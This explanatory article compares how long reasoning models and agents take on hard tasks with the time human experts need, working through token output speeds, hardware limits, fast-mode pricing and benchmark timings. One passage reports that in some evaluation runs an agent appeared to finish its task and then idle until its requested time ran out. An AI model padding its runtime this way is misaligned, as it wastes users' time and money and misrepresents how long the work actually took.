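# How long reasoning models and AI agents take on hard tasks, compared with human experts

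## What is being timed, and why AI is expected to be faster

People usually describe an AI system's speed by comparing how long it takes to complete a task from start to finish with how long a skilled person needs for the same task. For short pieces of text, AI is clearly faster than a person, since a chatbot can draft an ordinary letter in seconds. On hard tasks, its advantage can be smaller. Since 2024, AI developers have built systems that write long passages of intermediate reasoning, run programs, read the results and try again before they deliver anything. All of this takes time, so a system that writes far faster than any typist can still spend an hour on a software repair that an expert would finish in two hours.

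### Basic terms

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens come to about 75 English words. The model can process its input tokens in parallel, but it writes its output one token at a time because each new token depends on those before it. Its output speed is the number of tokens per second it writes in one continuous stream.

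Developers train reasoning models to write intermediate text, called the reasoning chain, which serves as working memory before they answer. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing down their thoughts. The chain makes up much of what these models write. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues studied two freely downloadable models and found that reasoning made up 46% to 68% of the output of Google's Gemma 4, depending on the kind of work, and 29% to 41% of the output of Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Users have to wait for the model to write all of this reasoning, even if they don't read it.

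An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. Each turn of the loop is a step. An agent repairing a program might open a file in one step, run the tests in the next and then edit a line. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, explains that the steps run one at a time because the tool cannot start until the model has finished writing the request, and the model cannot continue until the tool returns its result.

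Wall-clock time is the total time from the start of a task to its end, including waiting. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured it with a timer that ran outside the agent's computing environment, from when the agent received the task until its session ended. Human completion time is the working time a skilled person needs to finish the same task. The speed ratio is human completion time divided by the AI's wall-clock time, so a ratio above 1 means the AI is faster. The ratio is meaningful only when both the person and the AI complete the task successfully.

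Elapsed time also depends on how long the user tells the agent to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents the same tasks with different requested working times. When the requested time grew sixteenfold, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran 12.1 times as long and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to have finished the task and then idled. A fair comparison of speed has to let the agent stop when the work is done.

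The time a single task takes depends on output speed rather than throughput, which is the number of tokens per second that a machine writes across all the streams it serves at once. A provider that advertises "tokens per second" may mean either. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates the trade-off between the two for 1,000 of the AI chips it projects for 2027. If the chips held as many copies of a very large model as fit in their memory, they would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, for a throughput of nearly 20 million tokens per second. If set up for speed, they would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each, for a throughput of 1.35 million. Each copy would write thirty times faster, but the chips would produce about a fifteenth as much text in total.

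Working hours also differ from calendar time. A person works about 8 hours a day, five days a week, which is 40 of the week's 168 hours, while a model can run for all 168. If a job takes an expert and an AI system 40 hours each, the speed ratio is 1, but the AI finishes within two days and the expert finishes at the end of the week. The longer working day gives the AI no advantage on a two-hour task that both start in the morning. AI work can also be delayed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, describes test campaigns of about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory should take about a day but typically take at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, runs need restarting and people have to review suspicious results.

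### Three claims about speed

"AI is faster" can mean that electronics switch faster than neurons, that models write text faster than people, or that AI finishes whole tasks sooner. Each claim needs its own evidence, but writers often conflate them.

The best-known version of the claim that computer hardware is faster than the brain comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. In an extract published by AI Impacts as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 signals per second and that of a microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times higher. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. Bostrom infers that a brain cannot use much more than a hundred sequential operations for anything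 it does in under a second, so it has to rely on doing many operations in parallel. More recently, If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. It argues that even if each neural operation took a thousand transistor operations to match, transistors would still be at least ten thousand times faster.

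Bostrom illustrated what such a factor would mean for work with a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. This is the simplest case of what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage, in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would need only seconds to read a book and a single afternoon to write a doctoral thesis. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years contain about 8.8 million hours and a millionth of that is 8.8 hours.

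This argument depends on the choice of example, though. An emulation goes through the same steps as the brain it copies, so speeding up the parts speeds up the whole by the same factor. A language model's steps don't correspond to a brain's in this way. It performs billions of arithmetic operations for every token, and it may write thousands of tokens to reach a point that an expert sees at once. People disagree about how good a guide processor clock speeds are to how fast a model reasons. Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, draws the more cautious conclusion that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and that present systems are far from the physical bounds. Gwern cites a demonstration in which special chips ran a mid-sized model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds, and guesses that enough engineering could bring that down to about 10 milliseconds.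 This is an argument about what is possible and doesn't establish how fast any existing system works.

The claim about writing is better supported, because anyone can watch a model write. The most familiar figure comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" as, among other things, millions of copies of a model that can "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10–100x human speed", though slow software or the physical world may limit them. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition word for word. A footnote in the 2024 essay bases the figure on current systems, which read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. At 500 words to the page, a person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read a page, and one who types 40 words a minute needs twelve and a half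 minutes to write one. The model is therefore about 60 times faster at reading and nearly 40 times faster at writing, both within Amodei's range.

The *AI 2027* scenario instead compares AI with human thinking speed, which it sets at 10 words per second, far faster than anyone types. The system that Amodei counts as tens of times faster than a human writer produces a page in 20 seconds, or 25 words per second, which would be 2.5 times the speed of human thought on this scale. The scenario's AI programmers work at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and their successors in September work at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a forecast from 2023, Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a 2030 model would process words 5 times as fast as people, with a range from 0.5 times, which is slower than a human, to 20 times. He thought that paying five times more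 for each unit of computation could raise the figure to 125 times.

If a model writes ten times as fast as an expert thinks but needs ten times as many words to reach the answer, the two finish together. The claim that AI completes tasks faster therefore needs evidence from timings of whole tasks. Its boldest versions are projections, such as Bostrom's thesis written in an afternoon and the line in *AI 2027* that "a year passes every week" among 300,000 AI researchers running at 50 times human speed. The *AI 2027* line compares round-the-clock thinking with an ordinary calendar year; in working hours, a week at that speed would come to about four years of a human career. Amodei's figures also vary with their purpose. In a single sentence, he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and imagines a country of AI geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for each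 of ours. Measured speedups are smaller. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the software tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. METR's better-known time horizons measure how difficult tasks are, not how long agents take.

The task claim matters because arguments about the power of AI usually multiply it by a number of copies. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay, Bostrom suggested that limited human brain power may be the main constraint on the development of civilization; if so, millions of fast artificial workers would remove it. Copies increase the total amount of work done, but they shorten a project only as far as it divides into independent parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses the example of looking up a fact: one person working ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner,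 while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a model equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed, which is as much labour as 1.5 million such programmers at normal speed. But a project that needs a year of consecutive work would take the fast group 12 days and the larger group a year. If the true speed ratio on hard tasks were 2, the project would take six months however many copies the company ran. Even in the scenario, speed does not translate fully into results, since the 50,000 accelerated programmers make research on AI methods only four times faster.

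### How the time adds up

To see what a speed ratio is made of, one has to split an agent's run into its parts. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) divides a model's response time into waiting in a queue, reading the input and writing the tokens one after another. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) adds the time that tools take. For an attempt of *n* steps, these combine into

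$$T_{\text{attempt}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i + r_i + \frac{w_i}{v} + u_i\right)$$

where, in step *i*, *q* is the queueing time, *r* the time to read the input, *w* the number of tokens written and *u* the tool time, while *v* is the output speed. The terms add up because each waits for the one before. If a step starts several tools at once, *u* runs until the last of them returns. The wall-clock time of the whole task is the sum over all attempts, failed ones included, plus the time for checking the result.

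Queueing time depends on how busy the provider's machines are. In the simple model used in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, a request takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as it would on an idle machine, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. At half capacity the time doubles, and at 90% it grows tenfold. In measurements included in *JS²* (2026), a study of how to schedule agents' requests, the main delay moved from writing to queueing as more requests arrived together. Reading takes much less time than writing. Yuan and colleagues found that writing took 91% to 98.6% of the model's time in their system, which kept the text of earlier steps in memory so that the model did not have to reprocess it.

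A running example puts numbers to this. An expert needs 2 hours for a software task. An agent does it in 40 steps, each with 20 seconds of model time and 10 seconds of tool time:

40 × (20 + 10) seconds = 1,200 seconds = 20 minutes

The speed ratio is 120 / 20 = 6. The figures are invented but typical. Most of the set-ups that Yuan and colleagues tested averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task. Tools take a third of the time here, and they took 16% to 37% of it on the three sets of tasks in *SPORK*. If queueing and reading take 2 of the 20 seconds and the output speed is 50 tokens per second, the agent writes 900 tokens per step, or 36,000 over the 40 steps.

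Now let the model reason at greater length, so that its time per step grows fourfold, to 80 seconds:

40 × (80 + 10) seconds = 3,600 seconds = 60 minutes

The speed ratio falls to 2 because the agent now writes 3,900 tokens per step instead of 900. Its output speed is still 50 tokens per second, so its lead over a human writer on any single sentence is as large as before. If each step took 170 seconds of model time, or about 8,400 tokens, the agent would need the full two hours, the same as the expert.

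## How fast a model can write one chain of thought

The agent in the running example writes 50 tokens per second, so a reasoning chain of 10,000 tokens takes it 200 seconds. Its operator cannot halve that time by having another machine write the second half, because token 5,001 depends on the 5,000 before it. To finish the same chain sooner, the operator has to cut the time per token. Memory, communication between chips, and the software that drives the chips limit how short that time can get, but cost usually stops operators well before they reach those limits.

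### What sets the time per token

A language model is a stack of layers, often between 60 and 100. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of learned numbers, called weights. To write a token, the model has to go through the layers in order, because each layer uses the output of the one before. The model then adds the new token to its input and goes through the layers again to write the next one. By contrast, it can process the tokens of a prompt together at each layer.

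Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain what this difference means for the hardware. During reading, the chip fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt. During writing, it uses the weight for a single token and then has to fetch it again for the next, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Memory therefore puts a ceiling on output speed:

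$$v \le \frac{B}{M}$$

Here *v* is the output speed, *B* is the memory bandwidth, meaning the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second, and *M* is the size in bytes of the weights that one token needs. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-less LLM Serving*, work through the case of a small model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each. It runs on an Nvidia A100, a chip that fetches 2,039 gigabytes (GB) per second:

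14 GB / 2,039 GB per second = 6.9 milliseconds per token, or about 145 tokens per second

The same chip can do 312 trillion arithmetic operations per second, and the model needs about 14 billion per token. If arithmetic were the only limit, the model could write about 22,000 tokens per second, roughly 150 times as many.

A model also writes more slowly as its chain of thought gets longer. It keeps a record of all earlier tokens, called the KV cache, and has to fetch it again for every new token. For Llama 3 70B, a freely downloadable model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh put this record at 1.3 GB after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB after about 128,000, compared with 140 GB for the weights. By the formula, output speed falls by nearly a quarter between those two points. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated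 a similar drop for the model on eight chips, from 486 to 378 tokens per second.

Real chips fall short of the memory ceiling, and those with the fastest memory fall furthest short. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed a 7-billion-weight model writing a single stream on several Nvidia chips. The L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, reached 81% of its ceiling and took 62 milliseconds per token. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth but was only about four times as fast, reaching 27% of its ceiling and taking 14.8 milliseconds per token. Chen attributes the shortfall to launch overhead, the time the computer's main processor takes to start each small operation on the chip separately, which is the same however fast the memory is. Recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it as a whole sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by 3%. The H100 still needed 11.8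 milliseconds per token, more than twice what its memory requires, so launch overhead explains only part of the gap.

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so operators spread the weights over several. Each chip then has less to fetch, but the chips must combine their results several times per layer before any of them can continue. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch, put both effects into a simple formula for the time per token on *N* chips:

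$$t = 2\,L\,k\,h\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right) + \frac{M}{N B}$$

*L* is the number of layers, *k* the number of times per layer that the chips combine results, and *h* the delay of one message between neighbouring chips. The communication time grows with the number of chips, while the memory time shrinks. Take Llama 3 70B on H100s, with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond. A single H100, if the weights fitted on it, would need 42 milliseconds per token and write 24 tokens per second. With 26 chips, the sum is:

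2.6 milliseconds of communication + 1.6 milliseconds of memory = 4.2 milliseconds per token, or about 235 tokens per second

With 52 chips, the memory time halves to 0.8 milliseconds, but communication rises to 4.0 milliseconds and the output speed drops to about 210 tokens per second. Adding chips beyond 26 therefore makes this model slower. For a model with the architecture that outside analysts attributed to GPT-4, Erdil's formula gives a maximum of 56 tokens per second, on 173 chips. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many weights writes half as fast.

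A calculation from July 2026 gives communication an even larger share. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, studied a model built like the Chinese DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 Nvidia H20 chips. It has 671 billion weights in a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights, here 37 billion. For a single stream, each chip has just 2.4 GB to fetch. That takes 0.6 milliseconds and would by itself allow more than 1,600 tokens per second. But the chips combine their results twice in each of 61 layers, and Liu measured a delay of 33 microseconds each time:

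122 × 33 microseconds = 4.0 milliseconds

Smaller items bring the total to 4.9 milliseconds per token, which limits speed to about 205 tokens per second. Adding chips would not raise this limit. The delay was the same between chips in one machine as between machines, so Liu attributed it to launch overhead rather than the cables. Systems that replay recorded operations reduce the delay to about 10 microseconds, which would raise the limit to roughly 480 tokens per second, so the 205 figure is specific to one set-up and its software. Davies and colleagues assumed a delay of only 1.5 microseconds and calculated 661 tokens per second for a DeepSeek model of the same size on 128 chips. In their analysis, faster memory could allow more than 2,000 tokens per second, but 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

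Some algorithms already produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have written. Diffusion language models start with a blank passage and fill in many positions at once over several rounds. The programmer Simon Willison tried one of these, Google's DiffusionGemma, and got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds (*16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*).

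### Fast copies or many copies

Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for many users' streams before fetching the next one. This is called batching, and it is the main reason tokens are cheap. In Erdil's simplest case, with one chip and short texts, batching doesn't slow the streams down until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, which happens at about 295 streams on an H100.

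In practice, streams slow each other down much earlier. The chips have to fetch a separate KV cache for each stream and exchange results for all of them, and in a mixture of experts different streams need different weights. In Liu's example, 64 streams, each with 8,000 tokens of context, together use nearly all of the experts. A pass then takes 20 to 32 milliseconds instead of 4.9, depending on how much of the work overlaps. Each stream writes 32 to 51 tokens per second, at most a quarter of the speed of a single stream, while total throughput rises from 205 to between 2,000 and 3,250 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues calculated a more extreme case, in which the 128 chips that could give one user 661 tokens per second could instead write 1.5 million tokens per second for a large number of users, who would get 17 each.

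Measurements on real systems also suggest that each stream runs more slowly when more streams run at once. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous streams made each token 2.6 times cheaper. If the hardware cost the same throughout, total throughput rose 2.6 times while the number of streams rose six times, so each stream ran at a little under half its former speed.

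Operators make the same choice when they divide a model among chips. Liu compared two arrangements. The one with the 205-token bound copies each user's KV cache to every chip and has room for about 70 simultaneous requests. The other stores each user's cache on a single chip and has room for about 644, but a lone stream on it can write at most 85 tokens per second. DeepSeek uses the second kind of arrangement, while the company cluster that Liu modelled uses the first. Dean's estimate for 2027, that the same chips could run 1,000 fast copies or 440,000 slow ones, involves this choice on a larger scale.

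Operators have mostly favoured running many slow copies of a model because their customers were people reading a screen. Lian and colleagues put the industry's target at 10 to 20 tokens per second, which is faster than people read. For an agent, though, any extra time per token makes the task take longer. Keeping waits short also reduces throughput. In a test with agents working on 64,000-token contexts, a tight limit on the wait for the first token cut the system's throughput from 5,130 to 2,050 tokens per second.

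### What a fast mode costs

Developers now sell faster output as a separate product. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 that offered 2.5 times the speed for up to six times the price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Anthropic did not explain how the mode worked. Goedecke guessed in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that Anthropic was serving the model in smaller batches, and later added a reader's suggestion that it was using more speculative decoding and throwing away more drafts. Either method would produce fewer useful tokens from the same hardware, which fits the higher price.

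The mark-up has since come down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. Vercel, a company that passes requests on to many AI providers, publishes speeds from live traffic for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists 47 tokens per second at $50 per million output tokens, and *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists 84 at $100. In an earlier case from Willison's notes, the Chinese developer Moonshot offered its model Kimi K2 at four times the speed in August 2025, for twice the price at first and four times the price from September.

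| Fast mode | Speed, relative to standard | Price, relative to standard | Price ratio divided by speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2 turbo (regular price) | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Fast) | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 or more |

For 10,000 output tokens, Astra's fast mode saves 94 seconds and adds 50 cents, or about $19 per hour of waiting avoided. Opus 4.6's fast mode saved 92 seconds for an extra $1.25, or about $49 per hour, assuming the standard speed of 65 tokens per second that Goedecke gives. Many experts cost more than $49 per hour. These figures leave out the higher price that fast modes also charge for input, which adds up for agents that read a lot.

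### Output speeds in 2026

At standard settings, the leading models write at about the speed of the running example. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second, slightly above Vercel's figure. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion for each token. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor.

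This is only modestly faster than in 2024, when Amodei estimated 20 seconds per page, which is about 33 tokens per second. Chips have improved a good deal since then, so operators have probably used most of the gain to run larger models and make tokens cheaper.

Special hardware allows much higher speeds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. It runs on chips from Cerebras, each made from a whole silicon wafer with 44 GB of very fast memory on it, so the weights travel a much shorter distance. OpenAI had previously reached such speeds only with a smaller model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which wrote more than 1,200 tokens per second on Cerebras chips in February 2026. Goedecke found that this model got confused and misused tools in ways the full model did not. According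 to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), Ultrafast mode does not reduce quality. In May, Cerebras also served Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at close to 1,000 tokens per second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*.

Small models can go faster still. The Canadian start-up Taalas built a chip for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and Willison reported in February 2026 that the model wrote 17,000 tokens per second on it. To reach that speed, Taalas compressed the weights to between three and six bits each.

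| Model and service | Tokens per second | Time to write 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47–54 | 185–213 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 189 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 128 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra (Fast) | 84 | 119 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 13 seconds |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | close to 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 8 seconds |
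| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 0.6 seconds |

Ultrafast writes 750 tokens, or about 560 words, per second. That is already faster than the AI researchers in the *AI 2027* scenario, who work at 500 words per second in September 2027. But the scenario has 300,000 of them, while OpenAI offers Ultrafast only to selected customers and says access will grow with capacity. A high output speed also doesn't guarantee an equally fast response, and a task that has to wait for tools speeds up by less than 14 times. VentureBeat reports that Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token response on Cerebras. Writing 500 tokens at the model's output speed there takes half a second, so the rest of the time presumably went to waiting, reading the prompt and reasoning before the answer.

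### Do models think faster than people?

The best-known argument that they don't is older than these services. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the comparison between the clock rates of chips and the firing rates of neurons. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, but nothing useful happens in one tick. Even fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30. The shortest possible matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a model's work, takes 4.5 microseconds on an A100, which is more than 6,000 ticks. One that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and at least two such multiplications per layer, one after the other:

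200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

Erdil then compared how much computation the brain and models do. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A leading model at the time needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so that much computation would produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the day thought faster than people.

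The objection to clock rates is sound, and one commenter pointed out that it applies to brains too, since a single firing of a neuron doesn't complete a thought either. But 50 tokens per second is not an upper limit, since Ultrafast runs at up to 15 times that speed. The figure of 100 microseconds assumes economical use of the chip. With the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the calculation gives 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second. An operator can also divide each multiplication among several chips, as Erdil's own 2025 paper does, and can use speculative decoding to get several tokens out of one pass. The calculation does explain why ordinary services, which have to use their chips economically, still write at around 50 tokens per second.

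One of several replies about what better hardware could do looked at the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Multiplying two large matrices takes an enormous number of operations, but nearly all can happen at the same time. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the critical path is one multiplication followed by about 14 rounds of addition. Two hundred such matrix multiplications in a row would need about 3,000 steps, which would take 3 microseconds per token at a billion steps per second. No real machine could come close, because the numbers also have to travel between parts of the chip, but the calculation shows that the mathematics itself is not what makes models slow.

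An engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every weight its own multiplier, and thought such hardware could run a million times faster than the brain. The engineer estimated that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100. Erdil replied that a chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. That is 300 times the brain's rate, which the engineer put at 1,000 per second, but far short of a million times. Taalas's chip, which is also built for a single model, shows that specialised hardware can bring very large gains, though so far only with a small model.

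Gwern estimates 10 milliseconds for a task that took 1.5 seconds by combining about ten possible changes. Some would produce each token faster, such as higher clock rates with stronger cooling, models with fewer layers, and chips with the weights built into the circuits. Others would reduce the number of tokens, such as larger vocabularies, terser reasoning chains, and programming languages designed for models to write. For a 150-fold speedup, ten independent changes would each need to make the task only about 1.65 times faster. But the changes are not fully independent, and shrinking a model usually makes it worse at hard tasks, so a model good enough to replace an expert might gain much less.

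Erdil's comparison with the brain's computing capacity is weaker. One commenter objected that the number of operations attributed to a brain describes what happens inside it, and that another system might get the same results with far less computation. A person also can't use that capacity to write 1,000 tokens per second. And the total amount of computation doesn't determine how soon an answer arrives, because that depends on how many steps have to be done one after another. In the discussion, Erdil accepted that models write faster than people, estimating about 20 words per second for models and one for people. (At 75 words per 100 tokens, 50 tokens per second is closer to 37 words per second.) Erdil concluded that AIs can think faster than humans, but that a comparison has to take the quality of the thinking into account. In Erdil's view, GPT-4 thought faster than GPT-3.5 on any nontrivial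 task, even though it took longer per token.

Erdil used chess to dispute another commenter's claim that whenever AI has managed a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Erdil argued that programs on home computers could also have matched the best players, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think than their opponents had. A critic doubted this, since home computers had very little memory and human players also improve with more time, perhaps by more than the programs did. The second objection applies to a match in which both sides get extra time, whereas Erdil was describing a program that takes much longer than a person to reach the same standard. Such a program is clearly possible, whether or not it could have run on a home computer in 1997, because a search can make up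 for poor judgement by examining more moves.

One participant applied this to language models, suggesting that if future systems used search to improve their answers, they might become slower than humans on hard enough tasks while remaining faster on easier ones. Reasoning models, which appeared later in 2024, similarly take longer when they write thousands of extra tokens to improve an answer.

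## How long a single hard question takes

When a model answers a hard question in one reasoning chain, without using tools, it spends nearly all the time generating text. The length of the chain, the model's output speed and the time an expert needs are therefore enough to work out whether the model or the expert finishes first.

### The break-even length

If an expert needs a time *H* and the model writes at an output speed *v*, the two finish together when the chain, including the final answer, has a length of

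$$L^* = v\,H$$

With a longer chain, the model is slower than the expert. With a shorter one it is faster, and the speed ratio is *L*\* divided by the chain's actual length. At 60 tokens per second, close to the standard speeds of late 2026, an expert's hour corresponds to

60 × 3,600 = 216,000 tokens

That is about 160,000 words, or two ordinary novels. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, at 750 tokens per second, would generate 2.7 million tokens in an hour.

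| Human completion time | Break-even at 60 tokens per second | Break-even at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (grade-school word problem) | 360 | 4,500 |
| 1 hour | 216,000 | 2.7 million |
| 100 minutes (Mathematical Olympiad problem) | 360,000 | 4.5 million |
| 8 hours (a day's calculation in theoretical physics) | 1.7 million | 21.6 million |

Alexander Wei of OpenAI gave the times for the word problem and the Olympiad problem as rough estimates for very good human solvers, as quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

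The formula slightly favours the model. Queueing and reading use up part of *H*, which matters for questions that people answer in seconds. Output speed also falls as a chain gets longer, so the real break-even for an eight-hour problem is lower than the table shows.

How many tokens a question takes depends on the model as well as the question, and some questions need no chain of thought at all. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on LessWrong, tested Astra on 37 sets of questions without letting it reason first. In 31 of them, the whole answer was a single token, which takes practically no time to write. Astra got at least 98% right on 10 of the 37 sets, compared with 4 for the older GPT-5.5. The post also estimates how long a task can take a person before Astra's success rate without a chain of thought drops to half, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.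 One set gives 25 minutes and another gives 7.2 hours, with an error range for the second that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

### Harder for people, longer for models

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. The models wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The pattern also held between types. Arithmetic took the least effort, and the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one, took the most.

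This is evidence that the same problems are hard for people and models, but it doesn't show which of them is faster. Suppose a model writes exactly 10 tokens for every second that people need to solve a problem. The correlation between tokens and human time is perfect, and at 60 tokens per second the model is six times as fast as people. If the model instead writes 100 tokens for every human second, the correlation is still perfect, but the model takes two-thirds longer than people. De Varda chose to count tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem. That makes sense for a study of effort, but a speed comparison also needs the model's output speed.

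Models whose reasoning length correlates similarly with human decision time can still differ widely in average reasoning length, as one experiment shows. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a content policy. Three reasoning models judged the same pairs. All three tended to use more reasoning tokens on pairs that took people longer, and the correlations were similarly strong. People took an average of 15.1 seconds per pair, so the break-even length at 60 tokens per second is 906 tokens.

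| Model | Average reasoning tokens per pair | Writing time at 60 tokens per second | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 303 | 5.1 seconds | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 898 | 15.0 seconds | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 1,600 | 26.7 seconds | 0.6 |

Davidson did not time the models, so the last two columns are based on one assumed output speed for all of them. At that speed, one model is three times as fast as people, one is equally fast and one is slower.

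The models also differed in how much longer they took on difficult pairs, where both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one. People needed 4.5 seconds more for these pairs. At the same token speed as before, the reported increases in tokens would add about 4 seconds for o3, 8 for Gemini and more than 30 for Grok. Grok's speed ratio would therefore be even lower on difficult pairs than on average. But these judgements take ordinary adults seconds, so they are a poor guide to problems that take an expert hours.

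### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions, in subjects from chemistry to literature, that usually take a PhD in the subject to answer. Cerebras, which makes the chips behind Ultrafast mode and so has an interest in the result, timed two models on the whole set in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode took 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Dividing by the number of questions gives

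40,260 seconds / 2,500 = 16 seconds per question for Ultrafast

282,420 seconds / 2,500 = 113 seconds per question for Fable 5

These averages are right if the models answered the questions one at a time, or if several questions ran at once and Cerebras added up the time spent on each. They are too low only if the totals are the elapsed time of runs that handled several questions at once. With ten at a time, for example, the true average for Fable 5 would be nearly 19 minutes.

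Cerebras does not explain how it calculated the totals. It dates the Fable 5 test July 13 to 15, and three calendar days have only 72 hours. Unless the dates are imprecise, the 78 hours cannot be elapsed time, and Cerebras must have added up overlapping runs. In that case, the average of 113 seconds is correct. The Ultrafast total would fit into its single day under either method, but Cerebras presumably used the same one for both totals.

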